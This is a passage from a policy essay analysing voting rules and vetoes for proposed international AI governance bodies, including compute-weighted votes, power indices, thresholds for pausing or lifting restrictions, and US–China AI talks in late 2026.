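A third proposal gives technical bodies the power to pause AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty with a computing threshold above which developers must submit to audits. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to study and test advanced AI. An international network of these institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

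Governments would consent to this power once, when they joined, and not each time the network used it. But the institutes, which are themselves government bodies, would still need a way to decide. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar organisations in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. If those seven had to be unanimous, the American institute alone could block a pause to protect an American developer. If four votes were enough to order a pause, it would need three others to refuse as well, and if two were enough, it would need five.

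Such a low threshold makes a pause hard to block but easy to order by mistake, so it would suit short pauses better than long ones. It also depends on the heads of the institutes being independent of their governments, because a government that could dismiss the head of its institute might use that threat to get a result it could not win by vote.

### What if votes followed computing capacity?

Forethought's 52% is a negotiated figure. Governments might prefer a formula, as at the International Monetary Fund, and AI computing capacity is an obvious basis for one because training the most capable models requires so much of it. According to October 2026 estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips that China makes itself), and about 18% everywhere else.

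If a decision needs a share *q* of the votes, a state with share *s* can pass it alone if *s* is at least *q*, and can block it alone if *s* is greater than 1 − *q*. With 72% of the votes, the United States can pass decisions alone at any threshold up to 72% and block them alone at any threshold above 28%.

No voting threshold would both remove the American veto and stop the United States from passing decisions alone. A member with at least half the votes, as the United States has, can meet by itself any threshold that the other members could meet without it.

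China's position depends on how the treaty measures capacity. Epoch AI put China's share of the computing power in large clusters at 15% in May 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, though many are less powerful.

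| Measure | China's share | China can block alone if the threshold is above |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | About 95% |
| Computing power located in China, acquired since 2022 | About 10% | About 90% |
| Large clusters located in China, May 2025 | 15% | 85% |
| Number of AI chips | About 18% | About 82% |

At a threshold of 84%, China would have a veto if votes were based on the number of chips, but not if they were based on any of the three measures of computing power. The result also depends on the period used to allocate votes. 何 puts the United States' share of the computing power acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%. At a threshold of 75%, the United States could decide alone if votes were based on those purchases, but would need partners if they were based on the total since 2022.

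Counting by location can also mislead, because a supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*). An American company may own a data centre in another country and rent it to customers in a third.

Under any of these formulas, countries could also gain votes by buying chips, which is awkward for a body that might have to limit them. The United States could reduce China's votes by tightening its export controls. Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates made up roughly a third of China's computing power through 2025, would be a further difficulty. Counting them would give China votes for chips it had obtained in breach of American law, but excluding them would give it less reason to declare them.

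### Adding a second test and a minimum size for blocks

Two features of the EU's voting rule, a second test based on the number of states and a minimum size for blocking groups, could reduce the power of the largest member. Suppose the United States has 72% of the votes, China has 10%, and 18 other countries have 1% each. The table shows three possible rules for this body of 20, with Shapley–Shubik indices in the last column.

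| To pass, a decision needs | Minimal blocking coalitions | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of capacity | The United States; China with any six of the 18; any 16 of the 18 | United States 54%, China 22%, others 1.3% each |
| 85% of capacity and 11 of the 20 states | The United States; China with any six of the 18; any ten of the 18 | United States 44%, China 12%, others 2.5% each |
| The same, but fewer than four states can never block | The United States with any three states; China with any six of the 18; any ten of the 18 | United States 29%, China 13%, others 3.2% each |

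The second test leaves the American veto in place. It mainly helps the small members, by reducing the number of them needed to block a decision from 16 to ten. The minimum size for a blocking coalition removes the veto, because any 17 states can then pass a decision, whatever their computing capacity. Seventeen of the small countries, with 17% of the world's computing power, could adopt a limit on AI training over the objections of the United States, China and one other state.

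To block a decision, the United States would need three partners from among 19 members, and even tiny ones would do, so it would rarely lose a vote it cared about. If it did lose, it could leave, and the limit would then not cover most of the world's AI computing power. A minimum size for blocking groups works in the EU partly because Germany and France have strong reasons to stay after losing a vote. A new AI body would have to give the United States comparable reasons to stay.

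### Adopting a restriction and lifting one

A veto can delay a safety measure or, once a restriction is in force, prevent its removal. The draft ban on superintelligence contains both kinds of veto.

| Decision under the draft | What the United States or China can do alone | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a training run that needs permission | Withhold its inspectors' approval | The restriction stays |
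| Exempt medical AI or self-driving cars | Veto the exemption | The restriction stays |
| Raise the limit on training | Veto the change | The restriction stays |
| Lower the limit permanently | Veto the change | No new restriction |
| Pause a training run that shows worrying abilities | Veto the technical body's order | The run continues |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Refuse consent | No inspection |

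The first three vetoes make the ban hard to weaken, and the other three make it hard to tighten or enforce. In an emergency, the director-general can lower the limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. The veto over pauses follows from the general rule that each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. Exempting pauses from this rule would remove that veto while keeping the ones that protect the ban, though a government might object to foreign officials stopping its companies' work.

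Leaving a limit unchanged may also weaken it over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would once have needed nine times as much computing. A country that wanted looser rules would then only have to block every update. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient methods, though compliance with that ban is probably harder to verify than the number of chips in a building.

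Because the limit needs updating, the voting rule matters more often. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. They also describe a separate argument for revising such thresholds every couple of months, which few consensus bodies could do.

A treaty could set different thresholds for adopting and lifting a restriction. In the body of 20, for example, adopting one might take 11 votes and lifting it 17. Ten states could then block a new restriction, but only four would be needed to keep an existing one in place. Governments that feared being stuck with a bad rule might vote against it or not join the treaty. An expiry date would reassure them, but each renewal would then require a new adoption vote, which ten states could block.

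A country may also vote to keep a restriction for reasons other than safety. Under the draft, the limits would last until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. The United States or China could then refuse to lift them because it expected the other to gain more from renewed competition. China might have such a reason as long as the United States had seven times its computing power.

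In Forethought's project, deploying a model and releasing it to the public are major decisions, so four founders could block either one under the stricter version of the rule. Members need the project's approval to train models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations outside the project, but neither giving that approval nor changing the limit is on the list of major decisions. So the United States could apparently grant an American company permission by itself.

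### Can a body include the leading AI states without giving them a veto?

If only the United States and China vote and neither can decide alone, each has a veto. A body can remove these vetoes only by giving votes to other states. Both broader participation and the removal of vetoes conflict with getting the two leading states to join.

Scher and colleagues give priority to getting the leading states to join, and accept the drawbacks that follow. Forethought's proposal gives other democracies some say, but only the United States has a veto, and China is less likely to join. If 17 of 20 states could outvote the other three, the rule would be unacceptable to the countries whose membership the body most needs, though it would satisfy the rest.

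Treating decisions to impose and to loosen restrictions separately may partly solve this problem. The leading states could agree in the treaty on the findings that would trigger a pause, such as a failed audit, and let a few safety institutes determine whether those findings applied to a model. The states could keep their vetoes over lifting a pause or raising a limit, where a veto tends to preserve a restriction, but they could not veto a pause. The United States would give up more than China, because it has more AI development to pause, and might ask for something in return.

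The right to withdraw would still limit what such a treaty could achieve. A state that can leave on three months' notice has something like a veto with a three-month delay, because it can threaten to withdraw over decisions it opposes. A longer notice period, or the loss of access to chips on leaving, would make that threat less credible but would also make governments more hesitant to join.

### The US–China talks of late 2026

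The United States and China have begun to discuss AI bilaterally. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had held a dialogue on AI by late September, even though President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. President Xi urged safeguards at a White House summit on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) summarises China's official account, which referred to continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI.

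The leaders also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. They also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

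The present talks resemble the proposed Executive Council, but they have no treaty behind them. Each side can block any joint rule by refusing to agree, and other countries have no vote. Deadlock under the draft ban would leave strict limits in place, whereas deadlock in the talks leaves each country free to develop AI as it likes. The two sides have not yet adopted any restriction that a veto could protect, so a veto can only prevent one.

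The safety channel is less likely to deadlock than the guardrails because either government can send a warning without the other's consent, though the other may ignore it. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest starting with measures to build confidence and share information before any ban. The two countries received about 82% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022, so a limit they both obeyed would cover most of the world's capacity even if no other country joined.

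Either country can also restrict the other without its agreement. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit. China had no vote on that decision and could respond only with measures of its own.
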